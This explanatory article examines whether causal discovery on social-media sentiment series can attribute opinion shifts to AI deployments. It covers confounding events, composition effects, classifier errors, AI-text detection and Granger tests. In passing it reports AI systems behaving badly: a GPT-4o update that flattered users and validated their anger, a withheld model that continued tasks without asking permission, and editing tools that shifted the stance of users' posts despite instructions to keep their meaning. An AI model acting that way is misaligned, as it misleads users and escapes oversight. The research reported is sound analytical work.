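# Can causal discovery on social media time series show that AI systems, and not other events, shifted public sentiment?

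## The question and the causal ideas it needs

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring which things influence which from non-experimental data. Researchers supply several variables, often measured daily, and get back a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Social media suits these methods because the data are easy to produce. Anyone who can collect posts can score each one for tone or political stance, then average the scores by day or week to get a *sentiment series*. Researchers and regulators want to use such series to learn whether AI systems move public opinion, but AI systems reach the public at the same time as everything else that moves opinion.

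On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in political comments on the discussion site Reddit, liberal authors then became more liberal, conservative authors became more conservative, and both became a little less hostile. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to ChatGPT, but they name other events that might explain them: the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling in June, the midterm elections on 8 November, and the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December.

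Attributing the change to ChatGPT requires knowing that the comments would have read differently that winter if OpenAI had not released it. Nobody observed that winter without the release, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence: how many commenters used ChatGPT, how their use could have affected the comments, and how the end of a campaign changes political talk regardless of ChatGPT.

### What counts as a deployment, and how it could move a series

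The AI systems at issue include chatbots that answer people in private, bots that reply in public from their own accounts, writing aids that draft or polish what people post, and ranking algorithms that select the posts each user sees. A *deployment* is the public release of such a system or a change to one already in use.

Changes to existing systems are easy to overlook. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran inside ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. An analyst who took deployment dates from launch announcements would have missed it. OpenAI also reported there that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's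 personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a before-and-after comparison for the model can span several deployments.

Deploying an AI system can change a sentiment series in three ways. One is persuasion. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about tax policy, change their view, and post accordingly. A ranking algorithm can also persuade people indirectly, by changing which arguments they read.

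AI systems can also shift sentiment by changing how people word their posts. A commenter whose opinion has not changed may let a writing aid phrase a reply, and the reply may come out milder or more partisan than the commenter would have made it. *Expressed opinion*, meaning what people post, then changes without any change in what they believe. Wang and colleagues make this reservation about their own result. If a share *s* of posts passes through an AI tool, and the tool shifts the sentiment score of those posts by *d*, the average score moves by *s* × *d*. For example, if 5 percent of posts shift by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, the average moves by 0.005.

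The remaining route is that people post about the AI system itself. Reddit users opened the r/ChatGPT forum one day after ChatGPT launched, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from its first three years. Thousands of delighted or furious posts about a chatbot will shift a platform's average tone, even if the chatbot wrote none of them and changed nobody's mind about anything else.

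These routes should produce different patterns over time. Talk about a product can peak on launch day. Persuasion and writing need users, and users arrive gradually. Willison (2023) quotes a New York Times report that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day two months after its debut. An effect through writing should therefore have built up over December and January. A jump in political tone on the first day would more likely have another cause.

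### Common causes, confounding events and reverse causation

Two variables can move together, although neither affects the other, when a *common cause* influences both. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) gives common causes as the standard reason why people mistake correlation for causation.

Take an invented run of 100 days, half of them quiet and half full of political news. News sends people to chatbots with questions, and it also makes their posts angrier. Chatbot use has no effect on anger whatever. The number of angry days might then look like this:

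| | Heavy chatbot use | Light chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 2 of 10 angry (20%) | 8 of 40 angry (20%) |
| News-filled days | 32 of 40 angry (80%) | 8 of 10 angry (80%) |
| All days | 34 of 50 angry (68%) | 16 of 50 angry (32%) |

Over all 100 days, anger is more than twice as common when chatbot use is heavy. Among the quiet days alone, or the news-filled days alone, the difference vanishes. Statisticians describe this by saying that chatbot use and anger are *independent given the news*:

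P(anger | chatbot use, news) = P(anger | news)

Once you know what kind of news day it was, also knowing how many people used a chatbot doesn't help you predict how angry the posts were. Constraint-based discovery, the branch of causal discovery that infers its diagrams from such independencies, depends on comparisons like this one. But this comparison is possible only if somebody recorded the news. Otherwise, the analyst has only the bottom row of the table.

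Even when we control for the right variable, a correlation can vanish for more than one reason. Suppose a launch leads to more AI-written comments, and those comments make the average tone milder. If we hold the amount of AI-written comments fixed, the launch no longer predicts tone, just as chatbot use stopped predicting anger above. But the launch did change the tone, through the comments. Hasan and colleagues explain that a chain (X → Y → Z) and a fork, where Y is a common cause (X ← Y → Z), imply the same independencies, so independence tests alone cannot distinguish them, though knowing the order of events in time often can.

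Holding a variable fixed can also create a correlation. Suppose a comment reaches the top of a thread either because an AI writing aid polished it or because it is funny, and that polish and humour are unrelated among comments in general. Among the top comments, the unpolished ones will mostly be funny, since humour is the other way to reach the top. A researcher who collects only top comments will therefore find a negative correlation between AI assistance and humour that does not exist across the whole platform. The shared effect, here reaching the top of the thread, is called a *collider*.

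An event that falls near a deployment and also moves sentiment is a *confounding event*, whether or not it influenced the deployment. Such an event can spoil an inference without being a common cause. The midterms, for example, fell near the release of ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that they led OpenAI to release it. The distinction matters in a study of many launches, because chance coincidences tend to even out over fifty of them, whereas a common cause recurs at each one.

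*Reverse causation* means that sentiment caused the deployment. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and withdrew GPT-4o. Users protested, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit complaint that received 10,000 upvotes. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users would keep the old model, and wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that it restored the model after feedback from a subset of its subscribers. An analyst who treated that restoration as a deployment would find angry posts before it and calmer ones after. The restoration may well have caused some of the calm, but the anger helped cause the restoration, and unusually negative sentiment tends to recover whatever a company does.

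### Stable relations, and the missing comparison

Most methods for time series also need *stationarity*, which here means that the relations between the variables stay the same over the whole period. For example, each extra political scandal might lower the average tone by 0.02 in October, before an election, but by only 0.005 in December, after it. A model that fits one number to both months will predict too much anger in December, and the unexpected calm will look like the effect of whatever arrived between the two months, as ChatGPT did in 2022. A change in a platform's moderation rules or in its mix of users could cause the same error. A successful AI system could also cause it, because the relation between news and tone may change if people start drafting their replies with a chatbot.

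Behind all of these problems is the comparison with *what would have happened otherwise*. Write *Y*ₜ(1) for the value of the series on day *t* with the deployment, and *Y*ₜ(0) for its value on the same day without it. The effect of the deployment on that day is

*Y*ₜ(1) − *Y*ₜ(0)

After the launch, researchers can measure only *Y*ₜ(1). Suppose average tone fell from 0.20 in early November to 0.14 in December, a drop of 0.06. If the end of the campaign alone would have lowered it to 0.15, the deployment accounts for a drop of 0.01. If the end of the campaign alone would have raised it to 0.22, the deployment accounts for a drop of 0.08, which is more than the observed change. Similarly, the deployment can have an effect even when average tone stays flat, if other events offset it.

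Analysts therefore have to substitute something for *Y*ₜ(0), and much of the disagreement between studies is about what to use. Dai and colleagues are unusually explicit about their choice. They assume that the share of posts on a given topic would stay roughly constant if nothing affected it, and they treat a change in that share shortly after a model release as possible evidence of an effect. They add that an explicitly causal claim would need a fuller analysis, which rests on assumptions that can be strong. Assuming a constant share is a reasonable starting point for a forum devoted to one product, but it would be very hard to defend for a political forum during an autumn election campaign.

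### Three claims that people run together

"ChatGPT changed political discussion" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim, *change*, is that the series was different after the date than before it, whatever the cause. Establishing this requires sound measurement and a test showing that the difference exceeds ordinary day-to-day variation.

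A claim about *influence* is a general claim that AI use regularly affects sentiment in a particular population and on a particular platform. Causal discovery aims to find this kind of relationship. Hasan and colleagues describe the output of any causal discovery method as a causal graph, or an equivalent table of which variables affect which. An arrow from "AI use" to "sentiment", if correct, means that intervening on AI use would change sentiment.

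*Attribution* means determining how much of one particular shift in sentiment was due to one particular deployment. Regulators who want to hold a company accountable need this answer, and so does anyone asking what shifted sentiment in the winter of 2022.

Showing that AI use influences sentiment in general does not show that it caused a particular shift. Chatbots might generally make political comments milder, and yet nearly all of the mildness of December 2022 could have come from the end of the campaign. An analyst who has found a causal arrow from AI use to sentiment would also need to know how strong the influence is, how much AI use rose because of the deployment, and what the other events of those weeks contributed. Conversely, a shift can have a clear cause without being evidence of a general influence. The withdrawal of GPT-4o set off a wave of angry posts, and few would hesitate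 to attribute that wave to OpenAI's decision, but it is almost no evidence about whether using chatbots makes people angrier in general. The people who wrote those posts named the cause of their anger, whereas most political comments from the month after ChatGPT's launch don't mention what influenced them.

### Why companies do not launch at random

Attributing a shift in sentiment to an AI launch would be easier if companies chose launch dates at random. Randomized trials are the standard way to establish cause and effect because chance assignment is unrelated to the other things that affect the outcome. A single random date could still fall near an election, but over many launches, elections would fall before and after equally often. Companies instead choose dates for their own reasons, some of which undermine causal inference more than others.

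According to the Reuters reporting in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get a product out as fast as possible. ChatGPT was ready in about two weeks. This history is mildly reassuring for a study of political comments, since nothing in it connects the launch date to the midterms. The election remains a confounding event but probably not a common cause of the launch and the comments. The same history is a problem for a study of how people feel about AI, because growing excitement about chatbots could have both hurried the launch and made posts more positive.

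Rival companies also sometimes release products at nearly the same time. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their leading models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). A daily time series cannot show how much of a shift in sentiment on that date was due to each company. A single company can also release several products at once. OpenAI promised more than 20 launches for its developer conference a week later (Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*).

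Readiness is a less troubling reason for the timing of a release. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Reece, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want, and it would continue tasks without asking permission. Such results have little to do with the public mood. But Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) noted that the decision also came during a wider push within the industry to slow the development of increasingly autonomous systems, and a public argument about AI safety can affect both a company's caution and the tone of posts about AI.

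Governments can also alter a release schedule, which can make the launch date unclear. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that OpenAI would give an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, at a time when the US government wanted to review new models before their public release. Analysts usually represent a launch with a *step variable*, which is 0 before the launch date and 1 from then on, but a staged release has no single date for the step.

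Some researchers have checked what a sentiment series measures. Others have worked out mathematically what causal discovery can recover when common causes are unmeasured, both for constraint-based methods and for Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another. Researchers have also tested these methods on simulated data, where the true causes are known, and applied them to data from real platforms. Further evidence comes from before-and-after studies of AI launches, from rollouts, bans and outages that affected only some people, and from randomized experiments.

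## What a platform sentiment series records

Before researchers can average posts into a sentiment series, they have to collect them, discard the ones they do not want, and score the rest. If *n* posts remain on day *t*, with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, that day's value is

*S*ₜ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

People's opinions affect each value in a platform sentiment series through what they write. But the value also depends on which posts the researchers obtained, who wrote them, and how the scoring method handles their wording. Any of these can change while everyone's opinion stays the same.

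### Collecting and filtering posts

Most researchers get posts through a platform's API, an interface that lets software request data, and the platform decides who may use it. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) documents how a change in access can affect a daily count. It examines the logs of Botometer, a public service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. Look-ups reached a monthly record of 79,621 in January 2023, declined as Twitter tightened access to its API, and fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July. Someone using look-ups to measure public worry about bots could mistake this fall for a drop in worry.

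Even a random sample of posts overrepresents people who post often. Twitter used to offer a public stream of about 1 percent of all tweets. Because the stream sampled tweets rather than people, an average over it gave someone who tweeted fifty times a day fifty times the weight of someone who tweeted once.

Researchers then filter the posts, usually by keyword, language or length, and try to remove bots. Otherwise, a bot that repeats one slogan five hundred times a day counts as five hundred posts, and the series jumps when the bot's owner switches it on or the platform bans it. Removing automated activity takes judgement. Botometer, for example, scores accounts from 0 to 1, but there is no agreed cut-off for calling an account a bot. To keep only the Botometer look-ups made by individual people, Elmas used rules about volume and speed that cut 250.8 million queries to 1.4 million, less than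 1 percent. Those were look-ups rather than posts, but when automated traffic is that heavy, the result depends a great deal on the filtering rules the researcher chooses.

Even a fixed filter can select different kinds of posts over time. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, scored only posts of at least 200 characters because their software is unreliable on shorter ones. In communities where people ask for practical advice, 54 percent of sampled posts were long enough in 2021–22 and 75 percent in 2024–25. In hobby communities, the share doubled from 21 to 42 percent. The average scores for the two periods would therefore describe different kinds of posts.

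### A change in who posts

Suppose a platform has two kinds of user. Hobbyists write posts with an average tone of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1, and political users write posts with an average tone of −0.20. An election approaches, some hobbyists go quiet, and political users post more:

| | Hobbyists (tone 0.30) | Political users (tone −0.20) | Average of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 700 posts a day | 300 posts a day | 0.15 |
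| October | 500 posts a day | 500 posts a day | 0.05 |

The average falls by 0.10, although neither group has changed its tone at all. In general, if group *g* writes a share *w* of the posts with average tone *m*, and a prime marks the later period, the change in the series is

Σ (*w*′ − *w*) × *m* + Σ *w*′ × (*m*′ − *m*)

where both sums run over the groups. The left-hand sum is the *composition effect*, due to the changed mix of posters. The right-hand sum is the change within groups. In the example the composition effect is −0.10 and the change within groups is zero.

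Composition effects are easily large enough to hide the effect of an AI system. The writing aid imagined earlier moved the average by only 0.005. A change of one percentage point in the mix of posts from these two groups would move it by the same amount.

Platforms' own decisions can change the mix of posts. Between June and August 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting in protest at new API prices, and in Ibrahim and Zaki's data, posts to advice communities rose steeply relative to posts to hobby communities. A change to the feed can be harder to notice. If the algorithm starts ranking political threads higher, a user who would have replied to a joke replies to an argument instead, and the average sentiment falls.

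Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same accounts throughout, or by averaging sentiment within each group and combining the averages with fixed weights. But the first method omits everyone who joined later, including anyone the AI system attracted. The second helps only if researchers know which groups matter and can tell who belongs to them.

### Posters and the public

Even if the mix of posters never changed, the series would describe only posters, while regulators who ask about public opinion usually mean everyone. Learning how the two groups differ requires a survey that doesn't recruit through the platform. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) uses the American National Election Studies, which draw their samples from postal addresses and interviewed 8,280 US citizens before the 2020 election and 5,521 before the 2024 one. Its subtitle summarizes the four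 years as "Decline, Fragmentation, and Enduring Polarization". If people leave platforms or spread out across them, the population a series measures changes even though the series still covers the same platform.

A constant difference in sentiment between posters and the public has little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If posters are always 0.10 more negative than everyone else, the 0.10 cancels out. The comparison can mislead when posters respond differently to events, and heavy users of a political forum very plausibly respond more strongly to an election than the rest of the public.

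There is some evidence that posts can stand in for polls after heavy correction. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads a user's posts and images and infers how that person would answer a survey. The method then matches users to a breakdown of the population to correct for groups over-represented on the platform. *PoSSUM* argues that the resulting polls are "on par with traditional polling methods". If that is right, posts contain a good deal of information about public opinion. But this gives little support to a raw daily average of tone, which involves neither the inference about each person nor the correction. The method also relies on a language model recognising people's views from their writing, which is harder if another language model has edited that writing.

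### Scoring tone and stance

Researchers score posts for *tone*, how positive or negative the wording is, or for *stance*, whether the writer is for or against something. The two often don't match. "I am furious that they banned abortion" is negative in tone but supports abortion rights. A tone series can therefore change while a stance series stays flat, and vice versa.

Sentiment classifiers make mistakes. Mistakes that stay the same over time mostly cancel out when comparing periods, but they may change when people start using AI to write. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) tested two common tone classifiers on 5,000 Yelp reviews and on AI paraphrases of them: VADER, which scores text using a list of positive and negative words, and a version of the neural network RoBERTa trained on tweets. The classifiers gave between 11.5 and 17.7 percent of paraphrases a different label from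 the original review. Yet RoBERTa was consistently more accurate on the paraphrases, and VADER mostly was too. The paper attributes this to paraphrasing removing the quirks of individual writers and leaving shorter, more typical expressions of praise or complaint.

Better accuracy can still distort a trend. Suppose half of all posts are negative and a classifier mistakes a fifth of these for positive, perhaps because they are sarcastic, but makes no other mistakes. It will label 60 percent of posts positive. If everyone then polishes their posts with AI and the sarcasm becomes plain complaint, the figure drops to 50 percent. Public sentiment seems to have worsened, but only because the classifier has stopped making mistakes. The Yelp figures come from complete paraphrases of consumer reviews, so a light edit to a political comment may well change the label less often.

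The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. *CLEAR* (2025) had the model Llama 3.1 improve written arguments, and found that their average polarity, a measure of tone, fell slightly from 13.2 to 11.4 percent. The paper concludes that the model tends to make texts more neutral. But *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a different effect when 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs to be more positive and more opinionated. The studies used different texts and different measures of tone, so both can be right. An analyst cannot reliably predict whether AI writing will calm or inflame a platform without testing the particular tool and classifier.

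AI editing also makes it harder to sort posters into groups. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers that guess an author's party from their writing chose "Democrat" more often after a language model had rewritten the text, even when the author was a Republican. A study that sorts authors this way would count more Democrats after a chatbot launch even if the same people were posting, and the composition correction described above would then add an error.

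### When an AI system edits the posts being measured

A language model can influence people's opinions and also write the posts used to measure them. In most studies of public opinion, the suspected cause does not produce the data. A new tax may anger people, but they write their own complaints. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, studies how much a model changes a text when it edits. The University of Oxford drew attention to the research in a July 2026 press release, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

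The team asked nine language models to improve existing tweets and to draft posts from one-sentence arguments, across 13 contested topics. Every request included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The team varied the wording of the request ("Improve the following post", for example) and collected five answers to each version. Five classifiers then scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, they classified about 87 percent of the tweets and 90 percent of the arguments correctly. The bias of an edit is the stance score after the edit minus the score before it.

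One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, shifted tweets on all six of the tweet topics by a statistically significant amount, towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those figures leave out posts whose stance reversed entirely, on the reasoning that users would rarely publish them. The team counted the reversals separately:

| Topic of tweet | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
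|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

In one case, a user mocked alarm about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model Ministral 3 8B failed to detect the sarcasm, replaced the hashtag with one for climate action, and raised the score from 0.21 to 0.97.

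Random classifier errors would produce reversals in both directions, so they cannot explain 60.8 percent one way and 0.4 percent the other. But a classifier that mistakes the cheerful, polished wording of AI prose for support could explain part of the gap. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to adopt a more conservative or liberal viewpoint, the bias shifted predictably, which suggests that the scores respond to real differences in the text. They also say that the work needs human participants to check the scores and to learn which edits people accept. Röttger and colleagues supply some evidence on acceptance, since their writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them.

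In the table, Gemma mostly turned atheist posts against atheism, while GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite change more often. A platform that replaced one model with the other behind an "improve my post" button could therefore reverse the direction of the bias in its time series overnight. Removing the button also counts as a deployment here. LinkedIn withdrew its version in 2026 after more than two years.

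Tsirtsis and colleagues go on to model what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In their model, which extends a standard one by Friedkin and Johnsen, each person's opinion is repeatedly updated to a mixture of their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions they read, with weight 1 − *λ*. The AI system turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, which pulls it towards a point *ν*. Call the average shift from a single round of editing *B*. If everyone uses the AI system, is equally stubborn and has equal influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by

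*B* × (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

With *m* = 0.9, very open-minded people (*λ* = 0.1) eventually shift by 4.7 times *B*, while people who give half the weight to their original view (*λ* = 0.5) shift by 0.9 times *B*. In simulations on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users, 60 percent of whom used the AI system, the shift reached 8.9 times *B* in the most favourable case. The amplification depends heavily on *λ*, which the team varied rather than measured, so a shift of 8.9 times *B* is possible under the model but is not an estimate for any actual platform.

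The model is useful because it separates people's opinions from what they post. Suppose everyone started using the AI system on the same day. The sentiment series would immediately jump by *B*, before anyone had changed their mind, and would keep moving as opinions changed. A researcher who has only the series can't tell how much of the movement comes from wording and how much from persuasion.

### Detecting AI use from the text

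To link sentiment to AI use, a researcher also needs a time series of AI use. Companies know how many people use their chatbots each day, but outsiders mostly see occasional totals. Many researchers therefore try to detect AI writing in the posts.

Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that Ibrahim and Zaki used, has a language model calculate how probable each word of a text was, given the words before it. It compares the total with what one would expect if the model had chosen the words:

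score = (log-probability of the actual words − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

Text scores high when its writer keeps choosing words that the model finds likely, as other language models tend to do.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested the detector on text similar to their own data. They took 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write a post to match each title, and then a reply to each post. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. For posts, the AUROC ranged from 0.966 for text by GPT-4o to 0.875 for text by GLM-5.2, a model released in 2026. For comments, it was 0.794 for GPT-4o and ranged from 0.664 down to 0.552, barely above chance, for the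 other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better on comments, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.698 for GLM-5.2.

When AI text is rare, even a detector that scores 0.966 can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. It might catch 90 percent of AI posts while wrongly flagging 10 percent of human ones. If 30 posts in 1,000 are AI-written, it would flag 27 of them along with 97 human posts, so nearly four in five flagged posts would be human-written.

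Ibrahim and Zaki avoid this by averaging the raw scores instead of labelling individual posts. They subtract the change in hobby communities from the change in advice communities, then divide the result by the gap between human and AI text scores in their calibration. The difference was 0.053 and the gap ranged from 2.48 for GPT-4o to 1.56 for GLM-5.2, so the share of AI-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Reweighting the posts to match the earlier period's lengths barely changed the result.

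This method works only because it includes a comparison group. Average AI-detector scores fell in every type of community between 2021–22 and 2024–25, by 0.102 in advice communities and 0.155 in hobby communities. A researcher with a single series would have concluded that people used less AI after chatbots became popular. The comparison removes any bias that stays constant, such as detectors' known tendency to flag writing by non-native English speakers, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change in who writes.

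Detection is less reliable for political sentiment. Many political arguments take place in comments, where detection is weakest, and the calibration used text written entirely by AI, whereas many people ask AI only for a light edit. If users move to models whose text is harder to detect, measured AI use can fall while actual use grows. Detectors also miss people who consult a chatbot and then write their own posts. The AI-use and sentiment series can also share errors, because the researcher computes both from the same posts. If campaign staff post many smooth, upbeat press releases in one day, both the detector's score and the tone score may rise with no AI involved.

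### AI systems that reply in public

Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), leaves a much better record. Users tag its account in a thread and it replies there, so each reply has a known author and a timestamp. Two large datasets from 2026 describe how people use it.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 requests to Grok and the replies to them from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the May incident in which Grok raised South African politics in unrelated threads. Users asked for information in about 37 percent of requests, for verification of a claim in 18 percent, and about a debate, such as who was right, in 12.5 percent. Politics featured in 38 percent of exchanges and entertainment in 35.5 percent. Another language model assigned these labels and agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a balanced accuracy of about 0.76),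 so small differences between categories are unreliable.

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads, with about 1.1 million tweets, from March to early October 2025. The threads' most common topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, and users often asked Grok to settle a political dispute. In both datasets, then, people use Grok in the kind of conversation that a political sentiment series would cover. But only 49 percent of requests in Bobek and colleagues' data were in English, so an English-only series would miss about half of the use.

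A count of Grok's replies is a poor measure of exposure. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, and 77 percent of users called on Grok only once. Migliarini and colleagues report a mean of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, but a few very popular replies could produce that mean. They also found that Grok's replies drew 37.5 percent fewer responses than human replies in the same threads. Weighting each reply by its views would measure exposure better.

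Grok's answers can also change while the number of replies stays the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" button by running its published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed a post's stance about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. When the team deleted a single guideline encouraging Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. X could edit that guideline at any time, and a series of reply counts would not record the change.

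The timing of Grok requests matters most for causal discovery. Users called on Grok a median of 5.2 hours after a thread began, and it answered in a median of 2.7 minutes. Four in five requests were replies to something already posted. Grok use therefore tends to follow the start of an argument, and the news behind the argument is a likely cause of both the Grok use and the thread's tone. In a daily series, the news, the angry posts and the call to Grok will often fall on the same day, so the data won't show their order.

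## Granger tests and the common cause they leave out

When the data do show the order of events, *Granger tests* can use that order to look for causes. These statistical tests are easy to run on a daily sentiment series. If chatbot use usually rises a day before posts turn angrier, a test may suggest that the chatbots caused the anger. But Granger tests also give false positives when something else affects both series at different speeds, as news easily can.

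### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger defined causation in terms of forecasting. Suppose you forecast *Y* as well as possible from all the information in the universe so far, then forecast it again without the history of *X*. If the second forecast is worse, *X* causes *Y*. Writing Ω for all that information and σ² for the variance of the forecast error, the condition is

σ²(*Y* | Ω) < σ²(*Y* | Ω without *X*)

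Under this definition, a common cause does little harm. If news drives both chatbot use and anger, Ω already includes the news, so the history of chatbot use adds nothing to the forecast. But nobody has Ω, and Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, called it the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions. He replaced it with whatever set of series the analyst considers relevant. He also raised what is now the main objection to Granger tests, that "spurious causality" may appear if the analyst leaves out a third series that drives the other two.

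### The usual test

An *autoregression* forecasts a series from its own past. To test whether *X* Granger-causes *Y*, an analyst fits one autoregression with only the past of *Y*, and another that adds the past of *X*:

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *b*ₚ*Y*(*t*−*p*) + error

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *b*ₚ*Y*(*t*−*p*) + *c*₁*X*(*t*−1) + … + *c*ₚ*X*(*t*−*p*) + error

The models are *nested*, because setting every *c* to zero turns the longer one into the shorter. The longer model always fits the data at least as well, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With *T* days of data, and RSS for the sum of a model's squared errors, the usual measure is

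F = [(RSS of shorter − RSS of longer) / *p*] / [RSS of longer / (*T* − 2*p* − 1)]

If past values of *X* don't improve the forecast, F averages about 1. With one lag and 200 days of data, F exceeds 3.9 only 5 percent of the time. The test works better for a series that rises and falls many times, such as daily chatbot use, than for a launch coded as a step variable, which changes once.

A *vector autoregression* (VAR) extends this to several series by forecasting each from the past of all of them. Analysts can then test both directions of influence and hold other series fixed. They can also add outside controls, which help to forecast the other series but which the model does not try to explain. De Kock and Hovy (2026), in *Triggered*, for example, controlled for news volume and the day of the week when they studied extremist forums. With a control *W*, the equation for sentiment becomes

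*Y*(*t*) = *a* + Σ *b*ₖ*Y*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *c*ₖ*X*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *d*ₖ*W*(*t*−*k*) + error

and *X* Granger-causes *Y* if any of the *c*ₖ differs from zero.

Each control added to a Granger test means more coefficients to estimate from the same data. With ten series and 14 daily lags, each equation has 140 coefficients, and a year provides only 365 daily observations. Tsapeli, Musolesi and Tino (2016) warn in *Non-parametric Causality Detection*, their study of Twitter sentiment and share prices, that noise can hide the signal when the number of variables approaches the number of observations.

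According to *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026), a VAR-based test assumes that the analyst knows the right number of lags, that the measurements are free of noise and of averaging over time, and that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, which is called *causal sufficiency*. A daily sentiment series is an average of imperfect scores, so it violates the assumptions about noise and averaging. It very probably violates causal sufficiency too.

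*Transfer entropy* serves the same purpose as a Granger test but doesn't assume that effects are linear. It measures how much the past of *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, once the past of *Y* is known. It can therefore detect an effect that a linear test would miss, such as chatbot use that inflames moderate threads and calms heated ones, with an average effect of zero. But it needs far more data, because the analyst has to estimate whole probability distributions instead of a few coefficients. For series with a joint normal distribution, Elvira notes, transfer entropy is exactly half of a standard measure of Granger causality, the logarithm of the ratio of the shorter model's error variance to the longer model's. Transfer entropy still measures prediction, so a missing common cause affects it in the same way.

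### A false positive from hidden news

News drives much of what people do online. *Road to the White House* (Brookhouse, Derr and colleagues, 2020) reports that during the 2020 Democratic primaries, daily counts of news articles and tweets about the same candidate had a correlation of 0.84 for Bernie Sanders and 0.74 for Joe Biden. Both counts spiked around debates and withdrawals.

Now suppose that *U*(*t*) is the amount of political news on day *t*, compared with an average day. It has variance 1, and each day's news is unrelated to the day before's. News raises AI activity *X* one day later, as people ask chatbots about it, and raises the anger of posts *Y* two days later, once arguments have got going:

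*X*(*t*) = *U*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

*Y*(*t*) = *U*(*t*−2) + *n*(*t*)

Here *e* and *n* are unrelated noise, each with variance 1. AI activity has no effect on anger, because *X* does not appear in the equation for *Y*.

An analyst who has no data on news regresses *Y*(*t*) on *X*(*t*−1). (The past of *Y* is no help in this example, so it can be left out.) Yesterday's AI activity is *U*(*t*−2) + *e*(*t*−1), which contains exactly the news that is making people angry today. The covariance of *X*(*t*−1) and *Y*(*t*) is 1, and each has variance 2, so

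coefficient = 1/2 = 0.5

R² = 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25

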